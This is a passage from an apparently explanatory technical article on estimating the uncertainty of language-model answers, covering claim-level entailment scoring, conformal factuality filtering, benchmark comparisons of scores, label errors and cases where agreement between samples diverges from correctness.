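In the last formula, M(k) cancels the division by M(k) in the second. What remains in the numerator is the sum of g(h, k) U(h) over all units and topics. Since each unit's memberships add up to 1, this is just the sum of U(h). The denominator is the number of units, N, for the same reason. The formulas therefore reduce to

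U = Σ U(h) / N,

which is the plain mean over units. The topics have no effect.

The five claims from the earlier example, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, confirm this. Suppose their memberships in topic A are 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and the rest of each claim's membership is in topic B. Topic A then has a mass of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.27, and topic B has a mass of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.645. The combined score is 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.645 = 0.42, which is one minus the mean claim score of 0.58. Any other memberships would give the same result.

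K-means memberships also add up to 1, since each unit belongs entirely to one topic. By these formulas, the last two rows of the ablation table should match the full method. They don't, so something other than the published aggregation must have produced the differences. In one worked example, Luo and colleagues describe giving more weight to sentences on the same topic when comparing a sentence with another answer. That could change the scores, but the formulas compare each unit with whole answers. The versions may also differ in whether a split sentence counts once or once per claim. The gain from clustering remains unexplained until someone reproduces the result with a full description. Anyone who implements the formulas as printed can leave the clustering out.

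### What skipping can hide

The rule for skipping sentences is harder to defend than the rule for splitting them. The classifier labelled 40% to 70% of sentences neutral. The program split about 30% to 50% of those and skipped the rest, so roughly a fifth to a half of all sentences received no score.

Some neutral sentences are opinions or closing remarks, but the classifier can also label an invented detail neutral. If the original answer says an actor won an award that none of the other four answers mentions, all four comparisons are neutral, the gap is close to zero, and the award drops out of the score. Suppose an answer has six well-supported sentences, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, and four sentences with invented details. AGSC gives the answer an uncertainty of 0.1, whereas counting the four sentences as unsupported would give 0.46.

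The gap rule can skip a sentence on which the samples disagree. If one sample entails the sentence, one contradicts it and two are neutral, neutral has the highest average probability. The averages for entailment and contradiction are about equal, so the gap between them is close to zero. The rule then misses the contradiction, which is the kind of evidence that sampling is meant to provide. A rule based on the sum of the two probabilities, instead of their difference, would catch this case.

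Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier without medical or legal knowledge may mistake a contradiction for a neutral statement, which would cause the program to skip false content. Their ablation shows that skipping neutral sentences works better than giving each one an uncertainty of 0.5, at least for predicting the factual precision of whole answers, but it doesn't show how many of the skipped sentences were false. A user interface could reduce the risk by marking skipped sentences as unchecked.

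### Removing doubtful claims

A program can use the claim scores to change the answer instead of reducing them to one number. Jiang and colleagues call this uncertainty-aware decoding. The program scores the claims, drops those below a chosen confidence threshold, and has a language model combine the rest into a coherent text. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.5 removes the claims scoring 0.2 and 0.1. This raises the mean score from 0.58 to 0.87, but the new mean is for a text with three claims instead of five.

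The claims can come from the original answer alone or from several samples. Jiang and colleagues tested both with GPT-3.5 on biographies of 180 people. Using several samples gave a better trade-off when the final text needed many claims, while using only the original answer reached a higher peak accuracy. Filtering raised factual precision by up to 18% over an ordinary answer with the same number of claims. Ranking claims by closeness in the claim graph, instead of by the share of answers that entail them, added another 2% to 4%. At 95% precision, ranking by closeness kept 70% more true claims than the best alternative.

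The CVS Health tutorial shows how imprecise filtering can be for a single answer. It applies the question-based method to 15 biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash and removes claims that score below 0.85, which raises factual precision from 67% to 73%. The program removes six of the 13 claims in a biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand. The automatic grader marks two of those six as true, her birth name and her service in the Royal Security Command. The program keeps the claim that she became a full general in 2017, which the grader marks as false.

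A threshold such as 0.85 has no clear meaning for an uncalibrated score. Filtering by agreement also tends to remove true but rarely mentioned details, such as the discovery of polonium, along with invented ones.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose the threshold so that the filtered answer contains no false claim with a chosen probability. Their method adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns almost any score into a guarantee by calibrating it on labelled examples:

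1. Collect answers to n prompts, split them into claims, score the claims and have people label each one as true or false.
2. For each answer, find the highest score that any false claim received. A threshold just above it would have removed every error from that answer.
3. Sort these n values from lowest to highest. For an allowed error rate of α, take the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
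4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above this value.

Suppose there are nine labelled answers, and their highest-scoring false claims have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95. For a guarantee of 80%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. The worked example keeps its claims scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. For 90%, the threshold is 0.95, and the example loses all its claims. For 95%, the position is 10, but there are only nine scores, so the program has to remove every claim from every answer.

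The proof relies on exchangeability, which means the new prompt could just as well have been one of the labelled ones. The score of the highest-scoring false claim in the new answer is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions among the ten values. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the filter removes that claim and every other false claim. If there are no ties, the probability of an error-free answer is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

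The guarantee covers whether anything in the answer is wrong. The procedure counts errors in whole answers and uses the scores only to rank claims, so the scores don't have to be calibrated and the claims don't have to be independent. The guarantee assumes that the rewritten text is true exactly when all the retained claims are, so the language model that writes it must not add or drop anything. A variant guarantees only that a chosen share of the retained claims is true, but Mohri and Hashimoto found that it gained little.

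The researchers tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelled the claims themselves. They scored each claim by the number of times it appeared in five further samples. About 25% of the original biographies were free of errors. Filtering out low-scoring claims raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For example, a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his birth date and award nominations but kept most of the details of his career. On Natural Questions, filtering raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On competition mathematics, it achieved a similar gain by removing a tenth.

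The probability of 1 − α is an average over prompts and over possible calibration sets. With so few labelled answers, the result for one calibration set could differ noticeably from the target. Mohri and Hashimoto report a standard deviation of about 0.09.

### What the guarantee costs

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how often this happens with GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B. Their systems searched Wikipedia before answering, and they scored claims by similarity to the retrieved passages instead of agreement between samples, but the filtering procedure was the same. For each dataset they used 60 questions, repeatedly dividing them into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. With a target of 95%, they found:

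| Model and dataset | Answers with anything left | Claims kept | Remaining answers without unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

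For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, these figures imply that about 98% of the filtered answers had no unsupported claims, but this includes the 83% of answers that were empty. Without filtering, 65% of answers were fully supported. After filtering, about 15% were both fully supported and non-empty. Accuracy among the non-empty answers was 89%, below the target, because the guarantee doesn't apply to that group separately.

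The small calibration set makes the problem worse. With 30 labelled answers and a target of 95%, the position is 30, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the calibration set determines the threshold. With 300 labelled answers, the position is 286, so the 14 most extreme answers could lie above the threshold.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that the guarantee can also be uneven. It holds on average over prompts, so high accuracy for famous people can offset low accuracy for obscure ones. Filtered biographies were less reliable when their subjects were probably rare in the training data. Cherian et al. developed a version of the guarantee that holds within chosen groups of prompts, and learned a better score by combining four existing ones. At a fixed level of 90%, the combined score kept 39% of the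 claims in medical answers, compared with 24% for a score based on agreement between samples.

They also let the guarantee vary from one prompt to the next, so that most answers keep at least 70% of their claims. When GPT-3.5 explained how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the entire answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. The stated probabilities were well calibrated in their tests, so a user can rely on them, but a 63% guarantee still leaves a 37% chance that the vaccine advice contains an error.

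The guarantee can fail if new prompts or answers differ from the labelled ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated the filter on claims by GPT-4 and applied it to answers by the small model Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, the share dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the calibration data restored the guarantee, but the filter then left many more answers empty. A company would therefore need new labelled answers if it changed its model or if its users started asking about new subjects.

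Deleting claims one at a time also causes trouble when they depend on each other. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) accepts independent filtering for biographies but not for arguments whose later steps need support from earlier ones. If the filter removes "x = 4" from a calculation and keeps "therefore 2x = 8", the remaining text may be true but no longer shows why. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) filters a graph of the steps instead, so that keeping a step also keeps the steps it depends on. This requires information about which steps depend on which, which may not be available.

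*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a method that samples complete answers with high total claim scores instead of deleting claims. The method calibrates the required total to reach the desired level of factuality. In its experiments, the answers were more useful than filtered ones, especially when claims depended strongly on each other. The method has difficulty when the model rarely or never produces an answer that reaches the required total.

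## Which scores find errors: head-to-head results

A filter that removes doubtful claims loses fewer true ones if its score ranks claims well. Much of the evidence on ranking comes from researchers testing their own new method against a few others. Two studies from 2026 instead compared a wide range of scores on the same tests.

### Short answers and three other tasks

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues compared uncertainty methods using the *LM-Polygraph* library in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024). Agnimo, Korba and colleagues object in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) that earlier evaluations mostly checked scores against general answer quality, not against a definition of hallucination. They used the same library to test 46 scores on Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B versions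 of Llama 2, all small models from 2023.

The models answered short factual questions from memory, and a larger model compared the answers with references. The models also wrote long answers on Wikipedia topics and answered questions about invented things, which they should have declined to answer. The fourth task used existing summaries and other texts that the models had based on a source. Human annotators had marked everything in these texts that the source did not support, even if it was true.

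The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models. "Degree" is the average disagreement between samples, computed from either entailment or non-contradiction probabilities. "LUQ" is the library's version, which compares whole answers.

| Score | Short questions | Long answers | Source-based texts | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree (entailment) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Degree (non-contradiction) | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
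| LUQ, whole answers | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Number of groups | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Length of the answer | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

On short questions, degree with entailment had one of the two highest averages. Its lead over the probability of the answer is no larger than the variation between models, but degree needs only text. The models got 86% to 93% of the graded questions wrong, so a good score mainly had to pick out the few correct answers, rather than the few errors a strong model would make.

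Semantic entropy did worse than counting the groups, which contradicts the results from 2023. A likely reason is that this implementation weights each answer by the product of its token probabilities, so longer wordings count for less. Farquhar and colleagues used the geometric mean to avoid this.

For long answers, non-contradiction did better than entailment. That makes sense when a score compares whole texts, because two long answers rarely entail each other even if both are accurate. An AUROC of 0.65 is nearly as good as the 0.67 reached by AlignScore, a trained model that checks an answer against a reference text, when it had the Wikipedia page.

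However, the grade for long answers depends on the number of supported claims as well as on accuracy. It is the harmonic mean of factual precision and the number of supported claims divided by 32 (capped at 1), and Agnimo and colleagues count any grade below 0.5 as an error. An answer with ten claims, all true, therefore counts as an error because its grade is 2 × 1 × 0.3125 / 1.3125 = 0.48.

On source-based texts, every score in the table that compares samples fell below 0.5. Samples tended to agree more on prompts whose texts contained unsupported statements, so agreement did not help find those statements. This reversal could arise because the task combines summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data, which may differ in both error rate and typical agreement.

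Knowing which score works best on one task gives little help in choosing one for another. Agnimo and colleagues compared rankings of the scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was only 0.09 to 0.13 between different tasks with the same model. Between different models on the same task, it was 0.66 for short questions and 0.71 for long answers, but only about 0.3 for the other two tasks.

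### Claims in long answers

Bouchard and colleagues tested methods that score individual claims and sentences. Five models each wrote 500 biographies and 400 texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with ten samples per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

The table shows the AUROC for separating supported from unsupported claims. Plain entailment is the average entailment probability over the samples, and closeness is computed from the claim graph. The question-based column gives the best of several versions. For stated confidence, the model rated each claim on a scale from "no chance" to "almost certain".

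| Answers | Plain entailment | Contrasted entailment | Non-contradiction | Closeness | Question-based | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Biographies, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Biographies, GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Biographies, GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
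| Biographies, Llama 4 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Science and geography, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Science and geography, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Science and geography, GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Science and geography, GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Science and geography, Llama 4 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

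Plain entailment is the better default because it found errors about as well as the graph scores and needs about a third as many comparisons. The best graph score was ahead in most rows, but always by less than 0.01.

Plain entailment also beat non-contradiction in every row and beat or tied with contrasted entailment. These figures suggest that a claim the samples don't mention is more likely to be unsupported, so neutral results are useful evidence even for long answers, which leave out many true details.

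The question-based scores were weak, mainly because claims this small rarely lead to questions with one correct answer. Asking the model to rate each claim did better in seven of the ten rows and takes only one call for each.

For scores that compare claims with samples, using three samples instead of one raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, while using more than five usually added less than 0.01.

### Why sentence scores look worse

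When Bouchard and colleagues tested whole sentences against the samples, plain entailment had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.72 on biographies and 0.56 to 0.67 on science and geography. Matching each sentence with its closest counterpart in every sample took about five times as many comparisons, but gave a higher AUROC in only three of the ten combinations of model and question set, by less than 0.01 each time.

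The labels differ, so the lower figures don't prove that claim scoring finds more errors. A sentence counts as unsupported if any claim in it is unsupported. With about five claims per sentence, about 20% of the sentences in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies would be fully supported if errors were independent. The actual share is 46%, so errors must cluster in certain sentences. Many sentences still mix true and false claims, and a sentence score has to detect a single false detail among several true ones.

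The two tests also covered different material. Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims from the claim test, since nobody can verify them, but kept every sentence in the sentence test. A direct comparison would score each sentence by its lowest claim score and check the results against the same sentence labels. Without that comparison, the main argument for scoring claims is that it shows the reader which detail is in doubt.

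### Ranking whole answers

For whole answers, Bouchard and colleagues averaged the scores of the claims or sentences and computed the correlation with factual precision. The table gives the range across the five models:

| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, plain entailment | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Claims, closeness | 0.57 to 0.74 | 0.14 to 0.52 |
| Claims, non-contradiction | 0.36 to 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.58 |
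| Questions about claims, non-contradiction | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Sentences, contrasted entailment | 0.33 to 0.52 | −0.03 to 0.20 |
| Whole answers, BERTScore | 0.54 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.21 |

On biographies, the scores that ranked claims best also ranked answers best. On science and geography, plain entailment ranked answers worse than non-contradiction for every model, although it still ranked claims better. A plausible reason is that the models were prompted for "some facts" about a subject, so each sample can contain different facts. Average entailment is then low even when all the facts are true. Non-contradiction is less sensitive to which facts appear. So are scores based on questions about the claims, because the model has to answer them whether or not it would have mentioned the fact.

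The best way to treat neutral results depends on the task as well as the length of the text. Plain entailment is suited to finding doubtful claims, but non-contradiction can be better for comparing answers to open-ended prompts.

Using the minimum claim score instead of the mean lowered the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The geometric mean and a rank-weighted average did better than the plain mean in about a fifth of cases, but not overall. The experiment doesn't show which rule best predicts whether an answer is free of errors.

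### What filtering removes

Dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of supported claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. Filtering helped for all five models on both question sets, and plain entailment generally gave the largest gains.

If 72% of all claims and 90% of the retained half were supported, then about 54% of the removed half were also supported. The filter therefore removed roughly four fifths of the unsupported claims, but also more than a third of the supported ones. That may be acceptable for a reference work, but someone who wants a full account of a person's life might prefer to see doubtful claims marked rather than removed.

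Bouchard and colleagues also warn that filtered text can look more certain than the original and lead readers to trust the errors that remain. Their software therefore reports the original answer and the score of every claim, including the claims it removed.

### Thresholds and calibration

A threshold usually has to be chosen using labelled examples, so reusing one across subjects would save labelling. Bouchard and colleagues tested whether this works on Llama 4's answers. They chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, which here combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims accepted. On biographies, plain entailment had an F1 of 0.840 with the threshold chosen on biographies and 0.812 with the one chosen on science and geography. On science and geography, F1 fell from 0.844 to 0.829 when the threshold came from biographies.

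The test can provide little evidence for the conclusion that thresholds transfer well between subjects. Wikipedia supported 68.6% of the claims in Llama 4's biographies, so accepting every claim gives an F1 of 2 × 0.686 / 1.686 = 0.81. For science and geography, accepting every claim gives 0.85. The transferred threshold was therefore no better than no threshold, and on science and geography the tuned threshold was no better either. A measure that gives more weight to catching false claims would be more informative.

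Thresholds don't transfer between scores. Applying the closeness score's threshold to the plain entailment score lowered F1 on biographies from 0.840 to 0.757, which is worse than accepting everything.

Plain entailment had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on science and geography. Contrasted entailment was about as well calibrated in most cases, but its ECE reached 0.30 on Llama 4's biographies. PageRank, a graph score, was among the best at ranking science and geography claims but had an ECE of about 0.7. PageRank values add up to 1 over the whole graph, so with some 85 claims and answers, the average value is about 0.01 and the ECE is nearly the same as the share of supported claims.

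Rescaling can correct such values. The claim scores that Abbasli and colleagues rescaled in August 2026 came from the formula

confidence = α × (share of samples that contain the claim) + (1 − α) × (verification score).

The verification score is the model's stated confidence or the average probability of the claim's tokens, and α is a weight chosen for each model. The formula's first term measures the same kind of support as NLI probabilities, though the formula doesn't use them.

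For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the best α was 1, so the claim-level method's score depended only on agreement between samples. The score was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.006, but its AUROC was just 0.62. The baseline, the average token probability of a directly prompted answer, was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.77, though its ECE was higher at 0.090.

The paper reports that its method lowered ECE on TriviaQA for every model, but its results table shows that ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.200 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.044 to 0.123 for Mistral. It fell from 0.310 to 0.126 for Qwen 2.5.

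### Errors in the labels

All these figures depend on labels that may be wrong. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade 400 claims and 400 sentences from each of four models, with half of each sample drawn from those that had originally passed. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.78 to 0.84 for claims and 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences. Agreement was similar when Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded its own text, so there was no sign of bias towards its own text. But both graders used the same Wikipedia articles, so they could give the same wrong label when an article left out a true fact.

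A simple formula gives the effect of random errors in the labels. Let a be the share of "supported" labels that are wrong and b the share of "unsupported" labels that are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the score, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b).

When a and b are both 0.1, a measured AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to a true AUROC of 0.86. The factor is the same for every score, so random errors don't change which score has the highest AUROC.

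Fadeeva and colleagues found that FActScore mislabelled 23% of the claims they checked. If a and b were both 0.23 here, a measured AUROC of 0.79 would imply a true AUROC above 1, which is impossible. Either the labels used by Bouchard and colleagues are more accurate than that, or the label errors are not random with respect to the scores.

Label errors are more harmful when they depend on the same thing as the score, because they can favour one method over another. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias shared by the labels and a score shifts AUROC in a consistent direction. More data doesn't remove this shift. The most severe shared bias it identifies is related to answer length, and it already affects benchmarks.

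Suppose there are 100 short and 100 long answers, and half of each group is correct. A grader wrongly rejects ten of the 50 correct long answers and makes no other mistakes. A confidence score that only ranks short answers above long ones should have an AUROC of 0.50, but these labels raise it to 0.55. Any score that falls with length, such as the probability of the whole answer, would be inflated in a similar way.

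Length should matter less for claim scores because claims are short, but these scores may share another bias with the labels. A true but obscure detail is likely to be missing from both the Wikipedia article and the samples. The grader then marks it as unsupported, and plain entailment gives it a low score, which counts as correctly finding an error. Non-contradiction would give the same claim a high score and be marked wrong. Some of plain entailment's advantage could therefore come from how FActScore treats missing facts. People could estimate how much by checking the low-scoring claims against more sources.

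Length can also be a real sign of error. In the source-based texts of Agnimo and colleagues, the share of Llama 2 13B's answers with an unsupported statement rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. A longer text has more places for an error, and one error is enough for the whole text to count as wrong. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than any of the uncertainty scores. Among texts of similar length, length was only slightly better than guessing. An uncertainty score should at least beat token count, which is easy to include as a baseline.

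### A test with exact answers

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoid using graders in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. Their benchmark, SALT, uses tasks with a single correct output that a program can compute, such as multiplying matrices, predicting what a piece of code returns, or writing the complement of a DNA sequence. The main results cover six tasks and more than 50 models. The smallest unit, called an atom, might be one number in a matrix, and a line might be a row.

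SALT mainly tests confidence derived from token probabilities or stated by the model, so it provides only indirect evidence about entailment scores. Token probabilities beat stated confidence in both ranking and calibration. Scores separated correct from incorrect lines much better than correct from incorrect atoms.

This doesn't clearly contradict the finding that claims are easier to rank than sentences, because the units are hardly comparable. SALT also compares atoms by position. If a model leaves out one letter near the start of a DNA sequence, many of the following letters count as wrong even though the model translated them correctly. These labels contain no grading errors, but we can't expect a model's confidence in a letter to predict its label. Amit and colleagues found that aligning the sequences first changed the results on some tasks.

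Their distinction between macro-AUROC and micro-AUROC is more useful for judging entailment scores. Macro-AUROC compares units from all answers, while micro-AUROC compares only units from the same answer. For example, a biography of a famous person might have nine true claims and one false one, all scoring 0.9, and a biography of an obscure person might have one true claim and nine false ones, all scoring 0.3. The macro-AUROC is then 0.90, but the micro-AUROC is 0.50 because every claim within a biography has the same score.

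The micro-AUROC is the relevant measure for a reader trying to find the errors in one biography. In SALT, it was between 0.45 and 0.7 for atoms for many models. Bouchard and colleagues report only pooled figures for claims, so their AUROC of up to 0.79 for plain entailment may partly reflect differences between well-known and obscure people. This could also help explain the lower figures for science and geography, because they chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category, which leaves fewer obscure subjects for a score to pick out.

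SALT also found that models that reason before answering had 78% higher precision and 61% better ECE than otherwise identical models, but 23% lower AUROC. Entailment scores may avoid this drop in AUROC because they compare finished answers and don't use token probabilities. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, plain entailment ranked claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which both reason by default, about as well as claims from the other three models. The tests did not vary the amount of reasoning, though, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

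## When agreement and correctness come apart

Even the best claim scores in these tests rank a false claim above a true one in about a fifth of all pairs. Drawing more than five samples hardly helps, so much of the problem must lie in the step from "the samples agree" to "the claim is true". That step needs four premises:

1. A model that doesn't know an answer gives different answers in different samples.
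2. A model that knows an answer gives the same one every time.
3. Each statement in a sampled answer is a separate piece of evidence.
4. Agreement comes from what the model has learned, and not from something in the prompt.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the first two. Let p be the share of questions a model answers correctly, a the share of its right answers on which all samples agree, and b the same share for its wrong answers. Then

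P(right, given that all samples agree) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, unanimous answers are right 97% of the time when the model's accuracy is 90%, but only 63% of the time when its accuracy is 30%. *Semantic Energy* (2025) does not give such a breakdown, but it reports that on some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

### Mistakes that every sample repeats

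Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples for each question that a model had answered wrongly. They called an error self-consistent if, according to an NLI classifier, the original answer and all the samples meant the same thing. They then tested how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two question sets:

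| Method | Self-consistent errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| The same, with a second model's activations | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.98 |

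The top row almost follows from the definition, since an error that every sample repeats has an entropy near zero. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't imply that those methods will fail. Self-consistent errors are harder for all of them to detect, even for classifiers that use the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text).

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Checking agreement between samples could therefore catch a smaller share of the larger models' mistakes. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

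Different models rarely shared these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Someone who can see only a model's text output could therefore compare an answer with samples from a different model, although Tan and colleagues tested activations instead.

Common misconceptions are an especially hard case. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy with simple classifiers trained on the models' activations, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit such misconceptions. For Qwen2-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 and the classifier 0.94. For three other models, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60 and the classifiers 0.80 to 0.92.

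Misconceptions have this effect because a language model learns to continue text the way people write it. If the training text often treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model may give "Sydney" a probability of 0.95. In about 60% of sets of ten samples, all ten answers will then be Sydney, and most of the remaining sets will contain only one different answer. Drawing 100 samples would only give a more precise estimate of the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer.

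The activations can still carry information that the answers don't. Cho and colleagues shifted Qwen2-7B's activations along the direction that their classifier used. The error rate of the model's own answers rose to 0.61 when they shifted one way and fell to 0.52 when they shifted the other. Shifts in random directions had almost no effect.

The gap between 0.58 and 0.94 probably overstates the advantage. The classifiers judged one right and one wrong answer supplied for each question, not answers the model had written. Semantic entropy has a single value per question, so it is the same for both answers, whatever the subject. The classifiers also need labelled examples and access to the model's internals. Those trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned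 models.

On those three ordinary sets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a classifier that read the model's activations.

### Right answers that differ

A good model asked to name an animal that lives in the desert might give eight different animals equally often. Its semantic entropy would be ln 8, or 2.08 nats, although every answer is right. If a model asked for a country's capital gives two wrong cities equally often, its semantic entropy is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

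*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) isolates such effects with a dataset of 539 questions in three versions. One version has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several right answers. The last leaves out a key detail, so no one can answer it without asking what the user means. Human annotators checked every question.

The table shows the prediction rejection ratio averaged over five models. The ratio is 0 for random rejection and 1 for an ideal score. The last column covers a mix of single-answer and ambiguous questions, and any direct answer to an ambiguous question counts as an error.

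| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Eigenvalue score | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Degree | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Number of groups | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The losses are about as large for the probability of the answer as for the entailment scores. This makes sense because a model that can produce several good answers has to divide its probability among them.

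A model that can produce more of the correct answers may therefore appear less certain. For Llama 3.3 70B, the ratio for semantic entropy fell from 0.74 on questions with one right answer to 0.24 on questions with several. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.64, perhaps because the smaller model often produces only one of the right answers and repeats it. The figures for GPT-4.1 also fell sharply, but they are less reliable because it got only 28 single-answer and 44 multiple-answer questions wrong.

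Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, and three of the five never did. They usually stuck to one interpretation, so their samples agreed. A user who asks "Who won the race?" may get the same winner ten times, but for a race they didn't mean. In *Why Don't You Know?*, uncertainty was typically lower for ambiguous questions than for ordinary wrong answers.

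Other evidence supports this but differs on how much ambiguity matters. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that existing scores were close to random on ambiguous questions. *MAQA* (2024) reports a much smaller loss from ambiguity than from multiple answers, and attributes this to most of its ambiguous questions still calling for a single answer.

Vashurin and colleagues respond by splitting the entropy into parts that call for different actions:

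total entropy = entropy left after clarification + entropy that clarification removes + disagreement between models.

If "Who won the race?" could refer to two equally likely races, and all the models know both winners, the total entropy is 0.69 nats. Clarifying the question removes all of it, so the system should ask which race the user means. If the models disagree strongly, a better model could help. If the entropy would remain after clarification, the recommended response is to withhold the answer.

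To estimate these parts, they had GPT-5.6 Luna write five possible clarifications of each question and gave them to several models. In one test, they deleted the key information from 1,000 passages and tried to distinguish them from the intact versions. The entropy that clarification removes had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, slightly above the 0.73 to 0.78 for total entropy without clarifications. The advantage was larger on ambiguous questions without a passage, where total entropy was barely better than guessing.

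Total entropy was still good at finding errors, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.84 on well-specified questions without clarifications. These results support using total entropy to find wrong answers and a separate score to decide whether to ask the user for clarification.

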